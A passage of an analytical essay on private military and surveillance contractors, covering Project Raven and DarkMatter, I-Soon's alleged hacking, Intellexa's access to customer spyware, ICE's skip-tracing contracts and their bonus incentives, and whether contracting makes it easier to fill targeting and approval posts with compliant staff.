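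A shorter war probably spares some civilians, but their study measured the length of wars, not civilian deaths. A company under pressure to show quick results might also take more risks with bystanders. The finding is little reassurance about Haiti, where the government seems to have relied on one company for the drone campaign. Such research also depends on knowing which companies were present and what they did. Spear's role in Yemen stayed hidden for almost three years, and a dataset compiled in that time would have recorded the killings but not the company's involvement.

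### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

The Montreux Document is one of two international texts that set standards for armed companies working for states. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the drafting, and 17 states, including the United States, endorsed it in 2008. More than 50 now support it. The first part restates existing law. A government that hires a company keeps its own obligations under the law of war, and it may not contract out work that the law of war assigns to state officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The second part recommends about 70 good practices, including licensing companies, checking their past conduct and making sure that someone can investigate and punish abuses.

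The document creates no new legal duties and has no enforcement body. The UAE, Haiti and Israel seem not to have endorsed it, but the law in its first part binds them anyway. The document also makes recommendations to a company's home state, which for Spear, Vectus and the two companies in Gaza was the United States. As their home state, it was best placed to license and investigate them. It seems to have used its power to license Vectus, but CJA says it has not investigated Spear.

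The International Code of Conduct sets rules for the companies themselves, which began signing it in 2010. Since 2013, an association in Geneva run by companies, governments and civil society groups has certified and monitored members and handled complaints. Members must vet and train their staff. Their guards may shoot at people only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. A company that helps a state enforce the law must follow the international rules on police use of force.

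Spear's bomb would plainly have broken the Code. Attacking a gang leader at a party would also be hard to justify under it, unless he was about to kill someone. Haiti's government could answer that it is fighting an armed conflict, in which the law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat. That argument might help under the law of war, but the Code limits the use of firearms more strictly.

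None of the four companies appears to have belonged to the association. The association's strongest sanction is expulsion, which matters only to a company whose customers require membership. The US State Department requires it of the companies that guard its diplomats, but the UAE and Haiti are not known to have asked for it.

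## Surveillance companies that find or choose people for states

Spear's men in Yemen received their targets from an Emirati officer, but surveillance companies sometimes supply the names themselves. The least involved companies only sell a tool, such as software that breaks into phones, and may never learn whose phones officials open with it. Others run the tool for the state. Their employees usually need a name from the customer before they can start, so they know whom they are spying on. A few companies also propose people the state did not ask about.

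A company that moves from selling surveillance tools to operating them learns more about individual targets, which gives its employees more chances to refuse. But its income may also depend more directly on how many people it finds.

### Project Raven

From about 2009 an American company, CyberPoint, provided cyber services to an Emirati government agency. One of its contracts, codenamed Raven, covered hacking. Many people working on it had come from US intelligence agencies, and some still held American security clearances. US law treats help with some hacking systems as a defence export, so CyberPoint needed the State Department's permission. Its last agreement, signed in 2014, barred all parties from hacking Americans or anyone else in the United States.

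In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, swore to an account of what happened next. The published version withholds both employers' names, but the U.S. State Department (2023) identified the second as DarkMatter in papers about one of the three men.

Around October 2015, all three agreed to join DarkMatter, an Emirati competitor to which the government was moving the work. DarkMatter knew too little about hacking to take over by itself, so it hired CyberPoint's managers at higher pay. They started in January 2016, in the same building and at the same terminals. CyberPoint had warned them, in writing and in conversation, that Americans could not lawfully do this work for DarkMatter without a new licence, but none of them applied for one.

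The daily work hardly changed. But the ban on American targets had been a condition of CyberPoint's licence, and DarkMatter had no licence and no obvious need to comply with an American regulator.

It is unclear how many people turned DarkMatter down. For about two months, employees who stayed at CyberPoint worked beside former colleagues who had moved to DarkMatter. Some of the CyberPoint employees objected to sharing details of the licensed work because doing so would breach export rules, but DarkMatter's managers got the details anyway. The sworn account includes no objection to the choice of a target.

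The managers then built a much more powerful system called Karma. In about May 2016 Baier paid an American company roughly $750,000 for an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. This one opened certain smartphones without the owner touching anything, but as delivered it alerted the phone's user and collected no information. DarkMatter's staff modified it, combined it with other malicious software and disguised where the attacks came from. They built a second version around another American company's exploit, which came in a package costing more than $1.3 million. The second version worked in 90 to 95 per cent of attempts until the phone's maker updated its software in about August 2017. DarkMatter ran Karma as a spying service that carried out thousands of operations.

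Formally, the Emirati government still chose the targets. Baier took orders from one of its agencies, and Adams briefed officials on operations against targets that the agency had approved. But that approval doesn't show who proposed them. DarkMatter's hackers also broke into the accounts of their main targets' relatives, employees and associates to reach the main targets. If officials approved only the main targets, the company's staff decided which of these other people to hack.

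In September 2021 prosecutors agreed to defer charges that the three men had conspired to break export-control and computer-fraud laws. In return, the men had to cooperate with the FBI, permanently give up their American security clearances and never again work for the Emirati security services. They also agreed to pay a combined $1.685 million, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

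The payments were $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000, the minimum each man admitted to having gained after US income tax. The settlement therefore took back roughly what they had earned, and perhaps less. Someone who thought he had a fair chance of never being caught could still have expected to profit, unless he highly valued his clearance and future career in the United States.

### I-Soon's stock of stolen email

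DarkMatter's staff had at least a customer's order to point to. According to American prosecutors, the Chinese hacking company I-Soon sometimes worked without one.

Documents leaked from I-Soon in 2024 mainly showed the company targeting foreign governments, such as those of India, Taiwan and Mongolia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) announced charges against I-Soon employees, members of another hacking group and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. According to Fortune (2025), the I-Soon indictment alleged that the company had also targeted a wide range of Chinese dissidents, religious organisations and media outlets in the United States. CyberScoop lists the Defense Intelligence Agency and the New York State Assembly among the other alleged victims.

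Prosecutors accuse the two officers of assigning some of the targets. In other cases, according to the Associated Press, the hackers picked the targets themselves, then tried to sell the stolen data to the government. I-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

When a company hacks people before offering their data for sale, a government official's approval comes too late to protect them. The official can refuse to buy a dissident's emails, but the company has already read them and may offer them to another agency.

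At these prices, such a company could hack many people whose inboxes no agency would buy. Suppose, with an invented cost, that breaking into an inbox costs I-Soon $1,000. At the lowest price in the indictment, $10,000, it would break even if agencies bought one inbox in ten, even though the other nine went unsold. An employee who wanted to spare one of those nine people would have no agency order to refuse, so he would have to persuade his own company not to hack someone without a buyer.

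These are allegations, and the defendants have little reason to travel to an American court to contest them. The leak is independent evidence that I-Soon worked for the Chinese state, but it contained little about targets in the United States.

### What Intellexa's staff could see

Spyware makers usually respond to critics by saying that only their customers choose targets. This could be true even of a company that watches its customers use its spyware.

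Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analyses leaked files from Intellexa, which makes the phone spyware Predator. When Intellexa recorded some of its training videos, its staff could still connect remotely to customers' Predator systems, including systems on government premises. In one video, a trainee asked whether the screen showed a demonstration. The instructor replied that it was a live customer system, according to the TechCrunch article *Sanctioned spyware maker Intellexa had direct access to government espionage victims*.

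In the same article, a man whose company also services such systems gave a more innocent explanation, saying that customers grant remote access only during technical repairs and supervise it. In Amnesty International's *“Intellexa Leaks” investigation provides further evidence of spyware threats to human rights* (2025), one of its technologists said only that Intellexa seemed to have kept this access "at least in some cases".

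This weakens any claim that Intellexa could not have known what its customers were doing, but it does not establish that the company's staff chose a target or started an attack. The leaked files also contain technical evidence linking Predator to abuses in Greece and Egypt. An engineer who connects to a live system to fix a fault may see that the customer is spying on a journalist, but the engineer's job is to get the system working again. It is also easy to leave access in place when it is no longer needed. The contractors who could see the FBI's raw intercepts still had that access after finishing their work.

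### Finding people for ICE

The largest known US programme of this kind is for immigration enforcement. In February 2025 Politico reported that a group led by Erik Prince, whose company Vectus now works in Haiti, had proposed a private deportation force to the White House. The plan included a team to track people down and cash rewards for local police officers who held them. That October, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies about a tracking programme that WIRED found closely resembled the plan, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*.

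Skip tracing is a trade term for finding people who have moved. Under the draft terms in ICE's *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, the agency would send a company about 10,000 names. The company would search public records and social media, watch homes or workplaces if necessary, and return photographs and an address within 90 days. ICE could then close each case or have the company deliver documents to the person.

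The plan grew within weeks. WIRED's *ICE Offers Up to $280 Million to Immigrant-Tracking ‘Bounty Hunter’ Firms* described monthly batches of 50,000 cases, drawn from a list of 1.5 million people. In December 2025 ICE awarded 13 companies contracts worth up to $1.2 billion over two years, according to Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants*.

The companies ICE hires to find people vary widely. The Intercept's *10 Companies Have Already Made $1 Million as ICE Bounty Hunters* (2025) found that one, Bluehawk, has long worked for the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies and has a former head of Joint Special Operations Command among its advisers. Another, Fraud Inc., operates from an apartment in Conroe, Texas. A third, BI Incorporated, belongs to GEO Group, which also runs immigration detention centres and so can earn money from both finding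 people and holding them.

ICE spent little at first. According to WIRED, it had promised each company an opening order of at least $7.5 million, but Constellation's was only $767,469, so the terms presumably changed. Isenberg (2026) reported in *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants* that the agency placed $57.1 million in new orders with 14 companies in August 2026, each about three times the size of the company's first order. The two rounds total roughly $76 million, about 6 per cent of the $1.2 billion limit.

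In skip tracing, companies find people whom ICE has chosen. Other ICE contracts and plans bring companies closer to making that choice themselves. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* reports that ICE has paid AI Solutions 87, one of the skip-tracing companies, for software that the company claims can find a person and map their family and associates. The map may include relatives who were never on ICE's list.

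ICE has also planned to have contractors watch social media for leads. The draft work statement (ICE, 2025) would put them in two ICE centres, in Vermont and California, where ICE staff could ask them for information directly. The plan called for 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California, working around the clock, according to NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*. If they all worked 40-hour weeks in evenly spread shifts, about seven would be on duty across the two centres at any time.

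These contractors would generate leads for raids. VTDigger reported that they might also have to look into relatives and coworkers to find one person. Work could have begun in May 2026, but it is unclear whether ICE awarded the contract.

In August 2026 ICE hired Koniag Services to run a call centre in Tennessee for police forces that help enforce immigration law. The company will handle an estimated 6,000 to 7,000 requests a day. According to *Follow the Money* (Chapin, Wriston and m., 2026), it will also give officers "targeting materials" meant to reduce the number of people who are free while their immigration cases continue. Depending on what those materials contain, Koniag may be recommending whom to arrest.

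### The price of "not this one"

ICE's October 2025 request proposed higher pay for verifying someone's home or workplace on the first attempt, and extra pay for reporting within 48 hours. The eventual contracts pay bonuses for verifying a location within 7 or 14 days, according to the American Immigration Council's *ICE’s Private Bounty Hunters Use AI to Track Immigrants*. The president of Fraud Inc. told Scripps News that he aimed to find as many people as possible to take advantage of the bonuses.

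The contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know exactly what a company earns per person. Chapin and colleagues say the original task covered 1.2 million people, or about $1,000 each if ICE spends the full $1.2 billion. Suppose a company gets $500 for handling a case and another $500 for verifying the person's location within a week. An investigator finds a man with the right name and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance he is the one ICE wants. Checking properly would cost $150 in time.

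| What the investigator does | Average return to the company |
|---|---|
| Reports the match at once | $1,000 |
| Checks, and reports the match only if it is right | $700 |
| Replies "not this one" | $500 |

A salaried analyst would earn the same in all three cases, but the company loses $300 on average when its investigator is careful and $500 when he rejects the match outright. In delegation experiments, competition alone made agents less generous, and these companies compete for orders as well as bonuses.

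ICE could try to correct this with penalties, but they would have to be large. On these figures, three in ten unchecked matches are wrong. If ICE caught a quarter of those, it would have to charge $4,000 for each one it caught for checking to pay as well as not checking. It could also pay the same bonus for a well-documented finding that a match is wrong, which would cut the average cost of being careful from $300 to $150.

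The draft terms came close to that second solution. They counted a visit as verification even if it was inconclusive or showed that the person did not live there. But the bonus was for cases where the company "successfully verifies" a home or workplace, so it is unclear whether an honest report that the person did not live there would have qualified.

The proposed volume bonus, for companies that completed at least 90 per cent of their cases in time, could have had a sharper effect. A company that had completed 8,990 of its 10,000 cases by the last afternoon would have had a strong reason to accept ten doubtful matches to reach the threshold.

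ICE's request also proposed rewards for accuracy and for obeying the law, so its officials evidently saw the risk. But they can reward only the accuracy they can measure, and they may not learn that an address is wrong until officers arrive there. Those officers still decide whether to arrest anyone, so a contractor's mistake need not lead to a detention.

ICE has been more cautious about paying its own officers this way. FactCheck.org's *ICE Officers and Bonuses* reports that the agency quickly scrapped a proposed bonus for speeding up deportations, and that the Department of Homeland Security denies paying officers for each arrest. The Wall Street Journal reported that agents are rewarded for making arrests, but did not explain how. If the department's denial is accurate, the company that supplied an address may have earned a bonus for it, but an officer who doubts the address does not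 lose one by leaving without making an arrest.

### Nationality, pay and the freedom to leave

Raven's staff could cite a clear rule against targeting someone only if that person was American or in the United States. The 2014 agreement would have helped them much less to refuse to hack an Emirati dissident abroad. Even at DarkMatter, former US intelligence staff may have balked at American targets out of habit or fear of prosecution at home. I-Soon's employees had no comparable reason to spare Americans, since Chinese agencies were allegedly paying for Americans' email. ICE's programme is designed to target foreigners, so a contractor can't treat a target's nationality as a sign that something has gone wrong.

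In the one case where a company withdrew, the nationality of its owner mattered more than that of the people targeted. The American subsidiary of Capgemini, a French technology group, had the largest potential share of the skip-tracing work, at over $365 million. Its contracts for that work were worth $4.8 million when a campaign group revealed them and French ministers objected, according to National Technology News' *Capgemini to divest US unit following pressure over ICE contracts*. On 1 February 2026 Capgemini announced that it would sell the subsidiary. Capgemini's chief executive said he had only recently learned of the contract, Fortune (2026) reported.

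Capgemini could afford to sell its U.S. government subsidiary because the unit brought in only 0.4 per cent of its revenue. But the subsidiary relied on ICE for 65.3 per cent of its unclassified revenue from contracts it held directly with the government, according to Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026). A manager there who refused ICE's work would have put about $23 million a year at risk. An investigator whose firm has few other customers faces a similar risk on a smaller scale.

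The three Raven managers could also have left. They were experienced, had American clearances and could probably have found work at home, but DarkMatter offered them more money to stay in the same jobs. Pay seems to have influenced them more than the freedom to leave, although they may also have thought prosecution unlikely.

When a company leaves, the state can usually find another. ICE received 51 offers for its skip-tracing contracts, according to Federal Compass' *Skip Tracing Services Nationwide for ICE*. ABC Bourse's *Capgemini a finalisé la cession de sa filiale CGS à ITC Federal* (2026) reported that Capgemini completed the sale of its subsidiary CGS to ITC Federal on 30 September 2026. ITC Federal can continue the subsidiary's work for ICE.

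## Whether contracting makes it easier to fill approval posts with people who will say yes

A government that can usually find another company might also look for one whose people raise fewer doubts. That would be packing, the choice of approvers or their advisers to make sure of approval. The argument that contracting makes packing easier has five premises:

1. Companies can choose staff with fewer constraints than promotion boards or civil-service rules impose.
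2. The government can have contract staff removed faster than its own.
3. Outsiders are less likely to notice the changes.
4. Competition for contracts rewards companies whose people comply.
5. The people chosen in this way really affect the decision.

There seems to be no documented case of a government using a contract to fill a targeting unit with people who will say yes. The evidence consists of rules, incentives and a few comparable cases, and it supports some of the argument's premises much better than others.

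### Michaels's "yes" men and women

The law professor Jon Michaels (2015) gives the most developed version of the argument in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*. He argued that three groups share power inside US agencies: the leaders the president appoints, the tenured civil servants under them, and members of the public, who can comment on rules, ask for records and sue. Civil servants resemble judges in that leaders cannot easily dismiss them, and they gain no money by giving way. A leader who hands their work to a company therefore removes people who could have resisted.

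Michaels argued that the company's people would resist less because contractors have "good reason to be 'yes' men and women". Some open-government laws bind only agencies. A company can often increase its profit by doing a job faster or more superficially, which suits a leader who wants to avoid procedure. Even where speed doesn't affect its pay, the leader can replace the company fairly easily.

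Michaels worried less about the government losing control of its contractors, which worries most critics of privatisation, than about its leaders gaining too much control over everything else.

He acknowledged that no reliable data showed how many contractors exercise real discretion, and his examples came mostly from domestic agencies. He was also comparing contractors with tenured civil servants. In a drone video unit, most of the other analysts are airmen, who have no such tenure and must follow orders, so a contractor who replaces one doesn't displace someone with job protection like a judge's. The argument is stronger for a civilian agency such as ICE, where a company may do work that a tenured official would otherwise have done.

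### Choosing people

An Air Force officer reaches a senior post through promotion boards, and a career civil servant usually has to compete for a job under rules meant to reward merit, but a company can hire anyone who meets the contract's requirements. A clause in the Pentagon's contracting rules (DFARS) requires the company to check employees' backgrounds and medical fitness before they deploy abroad, but lets it choose freely among those who pass.

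The clearest sign that a company can use this freedom to find willing people comes from Yemen. Spear didn't need to test whether its recruits were willing to kill, because hearing about the job put off many of the people who might have refused later. Something similar happened when some of CyberPoint's staff moved to DarkMatter and others stayed behind.

A company that supplies video analysts has less choice, because there are few candidates and nearly all of them learned their professional standards in the military. Analysts at Hurlburt Field tended to stay when the contract changed hands, so a commander who hoped a new company would bring more agreeable staff might have found many of the same people there.

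Military experience is only a partial safeguard, since Spear's Isaac Gilmore had been a Navy SEAL and many of Raven's staff had worked for US intelligence agencies. But a small pool of candidates does make it harder to choose people for their compliance, at least while the work is ordinary enough that most of the pool will accept it.

### Removing them

The removal clause in DFARS gives the government discretion to remove anyone who interferes with "mission accomplishment". The clause provides no notice period, hearing or appeal for the employee.

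A narrower rule, in the *Remedies* section of the general federal purchasing regulation, lets the contracting officer have armed guards removed if they break the requirements that apply to them. Whether someone is interfering with a mission is much more a matter of opinion. An analyst who keeps reporting children near a truck that a commander wants to hit has broken no rule, but the commander might sincerely think the analyst is interfering.

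Removing a tenured civil servant normally takes written notice, a chance to reply and perhaps an appeal to an independent board. To justify weakening these protections, President Trump's order on senior civilian posts, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), cited figures on federal supervisors. Barely two-fifths believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believed they could do so for seriously poor work. These figures also fit the legal scholar Paul Verkuil's remark, quoted by Michaels, that officials often feel they have more control over contractors than over their own employees.

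A company's analyst is easier to remove than most civil servants but probably harder to remove than an airman. To fill a unit with people who will say yes, a commander only has to move doubters to other posts within the Air Force, and she can reassign an airman that afternoon. To move a contractor, she has to persuade a contracting officer to instruct the company, which then picks the replacement.

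Contracts make it easier to replace everybody at once. AFRICOM could decline the next option on ARIES without accusing any analyst of anything, then hire a rival company, if the rival could find enough people. Michaels made an exception for long contracts and for companies that officials can't realistically replace. Palantir may be one of those companies, since the Pentagon named it in 2023 as the only suitable supplier of its targeting system.

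Contractors can quit more easily than officers can, which might make them harder to pressure, but their resignations can also help someone who wants to fill approval posts with people who will say yes. If three analysts resign over a campaign and the company replaces them with people who know why they left, the unit becomes more compliant although nobody was dismissed. Resignations would protect the people being watched only if so many analysts left together that the company couldn't fill its shifts.

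### Who would notice

The president's order on senior civilian posts came with a 229-page appendix that lists each affected position by title and number. The order also requires the government to publish a list of such positions at least once a year. Reporters and unions can use these lists to work out which offices have lost protection. There seems to be no comparable list, or even a count, of analysts removed from contracts.

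Freedom-of-information requests may also not cover a company's own records, though Michaels noted that contractors have to release records they keep for an agency. The chat from a drone mission would probably count as an Air Force record, but a company manager's note about why he took an analyst off the night shift might not.

The rule on armed guards creates more of a record. Under *Remedies*, the contracting officer must enter a company's failure to comply in the government's databases of past performance. But quietly replacing a cautious analyst with a bolder one doesn't violate any requirement, so it wouldn't be recorded there.

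Airmen's reassignments are hardly more visible, because the Air Force doesn't announce that a sergeant has moved from video analysis to training. The premise therefore holds mainly for senior government posts, whose holders are known to reporters and often have lawyers. If a shift were packed with junior analysts who would say yes, colleagues would notice, but outsiders would find it about equally hard to detect whether the analysts worked for a contractor or the Air Force.

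### Whether companies earn more by agreeing

ICE's bonuses for quickly verifying addresses show how a contract can reward doubtful matches. In the delegation experiments, competition alone made hired agents less generous. The evidence from drone units is weaker. Companies there are paid for analysts' time, not per strike, and their customer needs accuracy as well as agreement.

The best-documented case is evidence against this, because SAIC still employed the primary screener from the Uruzgan mission a year after she had annoyed an Air Force crew. But one case can't show how companies usually behave, and the investigation had largely vindicated her by then, which would have made it awkward to dismiss her.

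Splitting the work between rival companies is another possible safeguard. If one company flies the drone and another interprets the pictures, as under ARIES, someone who wants a false agreement has to get it from both. This helps if the companies would lose by covering for each other, but much less if both depend on the same official for their next contract, because they then compete to please that official.

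The number of suppliers matters too. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* reports that Palantir and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. At first this gave the Pentagon more companies to choose from. If one of them comes to supply most of the software between a sensor and a strike, no rival will be inside the process to disagree with it.

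### From agreeable advice to an approval

The strongest objection to the argument is that the US government cannot lawfully give a contractor the post that approves a strike. But a contractor in an advisory job can still pre-empt the official's decision.

Choosing an adviser who will say yes matters more where an honest adviser would have been heeded. In the Uruzgan case, the captain never received the screener's most important message, so replacing her with someone who agreed with the crew might have made no difference. In a unit where the crew stops whenever an analyst tells it to, replacing the analyst with someone who agrees with the crew would remove an effective check.

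Using a contract to fill approval posts with people who will say yes matters most where officers rely heavily on contractors and have good reason to. Replacing an incompetent analyst whom everyone ignores would have little effect on what gets approved.

### Governments that pack their own posts

Like screeners, military lawyers advise and somebody else decides. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he didn't want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Lawyers under them advise commanders on strikes, as the lawyer at Kandahar did before the Uruzgan strike.

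Hegseth did not need a contract to dismiss these senior lawyers. A federal statute forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with their independent advice, or with that of lawyers assigned to military units, but it did not prevent the dismissals. A captain who advises a commander may have concluded from them that objecting is risky, though an administration can reasonably want advisers it trusts.

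The government has since weakened the protection of many senior civilians. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, issued a final rule creating a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the category covers career posts with influence over policy whose holders normally stay when the president changes. Under the rule, employees moved into the category lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal afterwards.

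On 3 June 2026 President Trump moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 agencies. The administration had once expected to transfer 50,000 employees. About 97 per cent of the positions were at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. The Defense Department had the most, with more than 1,600 position descriptions, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*.

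The Air Force's entries in the Federal Register include a deputy director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and "Intelligence Specialist" posts with 13 position descriptions. People that senior probably don't type messages to drone crews, but they may well supervise those who do, or write the instructions they follow. Bednar, a long-standing critic of the policy, noticed that many of the listed posts manage hiring, budgets and purchasing. He thought control over these managers would make it easier to control the daily work of everyone below them.

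The order states that agencies will fill the posts on merit, without regard to political affiliation. But Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that an official who believes her agency fired her for refusing something improper can no longer take a claim of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, the independent body that handles most such claims. Instead, OPM (2026) left each agency to enforce the ban on retaliation itself, so a Pentagon official would have to complain to the department she believes punished her. The Department of War (2026) issued its own policy on 1 June, two days before the transfers.

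The order also tells agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for employees in the new category. Easy dismissal and a financial reward are close to what Michaels thought made contractors pliable. In 2015 he named a second threat besides contracting, the "marketization of the bureaucracy," which makes civil servants resemble private employees. As that happens, a leader who wants agreement has less to gain by hiring a company.

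The category may still grow. FEDagent reported that an official said in June there were no plans to add more job titles. By August, however, the State Department was looking for more posts to convert. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) quotes an employee there who said the effort was "moving relatively fast". Several unions and advocacy groups are suing. The *Amended Complaint* (2026) in one suit, filed on 24 June, argues that the president is stripping career staff of protections that Congress required.

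Courts have begun to limit a more direct method, in which the administration fires career staff by citing the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In October a federal judge, Jesse Furman, ruled that such firings violated civil-service law and the separation of powers, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. In early December, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* that another such case could go ahead. Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport people and can release some of them from detention, so firing them comes closer to packing approval posts than most of these changes do.

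Governments can select staff as well as dismiss them. The administration added four essay questions to federal job applications, one of which asked how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Unions challenged this question in court and were still waiting for a decision in June (Wagner, 2026, *Unions urge court to force ruling in 'loyalty question' lawsuit*). In September, the public employees' union AFSCME (2026) announced that it had won a preliminary ruling against what it calls the "loyalty question".

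A government can fill its posts with compliant people without using contractors, but doing so directly attracts attention. The administration had to publish a rule and a list of posts, then defend them in several courts. Few people outside a unit would hear about it if a contracting officer asked a company to replace someone.

### Twelve approvers or two

The effect of replacing approvers depends on how many have to agree. Take again the invented case of independent approvers who each refuse one time in ten, any of whom can stop the act. With twelve of them, the chance that all agree is 0.9 to the power of twelve, or 28 per cent, so somebody stops the act 72 per cent of the time. Now suppose the government replaces some of them with people who refuse only one time in a hundred.

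| Approvers | Replaced | Chance that somebody stops the act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 72% |
| 12 | 8 | 39% |
| 12 | 12 | 11% |
| 2 | None | 19% |
| 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% |

Replacing one of two approvers with someone who will say yes leaves about the same protection as replacing all twelve in the larger group. The smaller targeting cells that software allows would therefore be easier to staff and to pack with agreeable people. Someone trying to pack a cell can find one such person by luck but needs a systematic way to find twelve.

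These percentages measure protection only if somebody ought to stop the act. Twelve approvers who refused good and bad strikes equally often would also block 72 per cent of the good ones, and a commander could fairly complain about them.

The result changes a great deal if the approvers do not decide independently. Suppose all twelve rely on a single company analyst and refuse only when he reports a doubt, which he does one time in ten. They then stop the act 10 per cent of the time. If the company replaces him with an analyst who reports a doubt one time in a hundred, the figure falls to 1 per cent, even though the same twelve government employees still hold the approval posts. If each approver also had a 1 per cent chance of refusing for reasons of her own, replacing the analyst would reduce the figure from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

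Approvers also react to what happens to their colleagues. After eight of the twelve have gone, the remaining four might be frightened into refusing only one time in twenty. Someone would then stop the act 25 per cent of the time, rather than 39 per cent. If the removals instead alarmed them into refusing one time in five, the figure would rise to 62 per cent. A packer would presumably prefer removals that frighten the remaining approvers without alerting outsiders who might support them.

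### Rules that would make packing harder

For each premise, there is a rule that would defeat or at least weaken it. US law already contains parts of some of these rules.

| Premise | Rule that would answer it | How far US law has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Companies choose staff more freely | Cap the share of a unit's posts that companies may fill | Agencies need "sufficient" staff of their own, with no figure |
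| Contract staff are easier to remove | Protect refusals made in good faith | Protects many reports of wrongdoing, but seldom refusals |
| Changes are harder to see | Publish how many people the government has removed, and why | A yearly list of reclassified government posts, but no count of contractors removed |
| Competition rewards compliance | Use different employers for people who check each other's work | No general requirement |
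| The people chosen affect the decision | Reserve the screener's post, and any power to call off a strike, for government personnel | Reserves the strike decision, but not the screener's post |

Reserving the screener's post for government personnel would be the simplest change. But the Air Force tends to move its own analysts just as they become good at the work, and an inexperienced airman who never refuses anything is no better than a contractor who sometimes does. The government can also fill its own posts with people who will say yes, so reserving them helps only if something else protects the people who hold them.

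A cap would guarantee a minimum number of approvers or advisers whom no company had chosen. In the example above, two protected approvers who each refused one time in ten would keep the chance of a refusal at 19 per cent or more, even if the other ten agreed to everything. Six would keep it at 47 per cent or more. Congress tried a related approach for 2012 and 2013, when it limited the Pentagon's total spending on contracted services to roughly the level planned for 2010 and ordered a 10 per cent cut in contracts that add company staff to government offices. These limits were temporary, and because they applied to money, a unit could have stayed within its budget with a contractor in every important post.

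A law protecting refusals is harder to write than one protecting reports, because an analyst who is simply bad at reading video could claim that he was refusing on principle. The law could protect an analyst who declines to confirm a target and records his reasons at the time, but still allow his removal if a review of many cases shows that he is often wrong. The DFARS clause already requires companies to tell employees abroad that they may "identify grievances without fear of reprisal". That right appears in a list with lunch breaks and prompt wages, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of targeting. The statute on military lawyers is a closer model, but the 2025 dismissals showed that it does little to protect the adviser's job, even though it protects the advice.

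The easiest step would be for the government to publish a yearly count of analyst removals for each command, without naming anybody or describing a mission. In Just Security, Laura Dickinson proposed a permanent inspector general who would also cover contractors inside the United States. Such an office could receive a report whenever a contracting officer had an analyst removed, and could compare the analyst's recent refusals with what was later found at the target.

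A shift with analysts from two companies looks more independent than one staffed by a single company, but if the commander who wants the strike influences both contract renewals, both companies have the same reason to agree with her. Mixing employers would work better if an office outside her command decided which company to keep and judged them partly on the mistakes they had caught.
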